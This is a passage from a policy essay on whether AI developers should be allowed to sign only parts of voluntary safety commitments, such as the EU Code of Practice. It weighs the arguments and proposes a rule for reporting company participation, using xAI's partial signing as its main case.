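Another argument is that the same terms don't suit every company. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to each company or its role in the supply chain. They cite companies that promised the White House they would protect model weights, although they largely don't develop models. Letting such a company skip that commitment would be more honest than having it sign a promise that barely applies to it.

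Companies can reasonably be excused from signing terms that don't apply to them, but that doesn't excuse xAI from signing the copyright chapter. The chapter clearly applies to xAI, which trains on crawled websites, and xAI declined it because it disliked the terms.

### The case against

If companies can sign part of a regime, they may accept only the least demanding commitments. A signature is informative when it commits a company to something that a less serious company would avoid. If everyone can drop the most demanding part, careful and careless companies can both call themselves signatories, and customers learn little from the label.

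The number of commitments a developer accepts is a poor measure of the burden it takes on. xAI accepted the longest chapter, but the limits on crawling that it avoided could easily have been more burdensome.

Partial signing can also reduce coverage. Suppose a regime has three terms and three companies, each of which dislikes a different term. If companies can choose which terms to accept, each accepts two, for a total of six acceptances out of a possible nine. If they must accept all the terms or none, the total is nine if they want to be called signatories enough to accept the term they dislike, and zero if they don't. Partial signing increases coverage only when the companies would otherwise have refused to sign.

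Partial signing so far seems to be mainly an xAI practice. Before it published the first list of signatories, the Commission had confirmed that companies could leave out chapters, and the five largest American signatories still accepted all three. If partial signing were going to undermine the Code quickly, we would expect at least one of them to have dropped the copyright chapter.

OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted limits on their crawlers that xAI hasn't, but that could change when the Commission revises the text and asks companies to sign again. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competition weakens voluntary commitments, because when one developer lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. If xAI gains a visible advantage in training data and suffers no penalty, OpenAI and Anthropic may question whether to keep their limits.

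The AI Act limits the damage from partial signing in the EU, but a company that signed the Seoul text without the promise to stop work would face no comparable constraint under the Seoul commitments. Axios describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have a durable alternative, and an official option to leave out the hardest promise would speed up that erosion.

How finely companies can divide a text also matters. The Code's chapters mostly work on their own, so a developer can test for dangerous capabilities without accepting the copyright rules. But the ten safety commitments depend on each other, because a promise to go ahead only if risks are acceptable means little from a company that hasn't promised to measure them. Organisers should therefore let companies choose which chapters to sign when the chapters cover separate subjects and a law covers what they leave out, but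 should not let them choose among the commitments inside a safety chapter.

### A rule for reporting participation

A fair report of who participates should credit xAI for what it signed without hiding what it declined. It should also avoid treating a small provider's two commitments as more than xAI's ten. These considerations suggest the following rule:

- Name the text and the date of the list, and say which companies you are counting.
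- Count separately for each risk, and don't average chapters or commitments into one score.
- For each company, state which parts it accepted and which parts it declined even though they applied to it.
- Report conduct separately from signatures, with the date and source of the evidence.
- Say who, if anyone, can check the company's claims.

As of 9 September 2026, six of the seven American developers had accepted the Code's chapter on severe risks, and five had also accepted the chapters on transparency and copyright. The table gives more detail for four companies.

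| Company | Chapters accepted | Applicable chapters declined | Public evidence of conduct | Outside checks promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All three | None | Published framework; highest score in the July 2026 index | AI Office and independent evaluators; an auditor under the White House accord |
| Mistral | Listed without qualification | None known | No published framework by June 2026; lowest score in the index | AI Office and independent evaluators, for any systemic-risk model |
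| xAI | Safety and security | Transparency and copyright | Published framework without defined risk tiers | AI Office and independent evaluators, on safety; an auditor under the accord |
| Meta | None | All three | Published framework and model reports | An auditor under the accord |

The Commission could make the rule much easier to follow by listing the chapters each company accepted next to its name. It already does this for xAI, and it should have the same information for the other 21 companies from the forms they signed.
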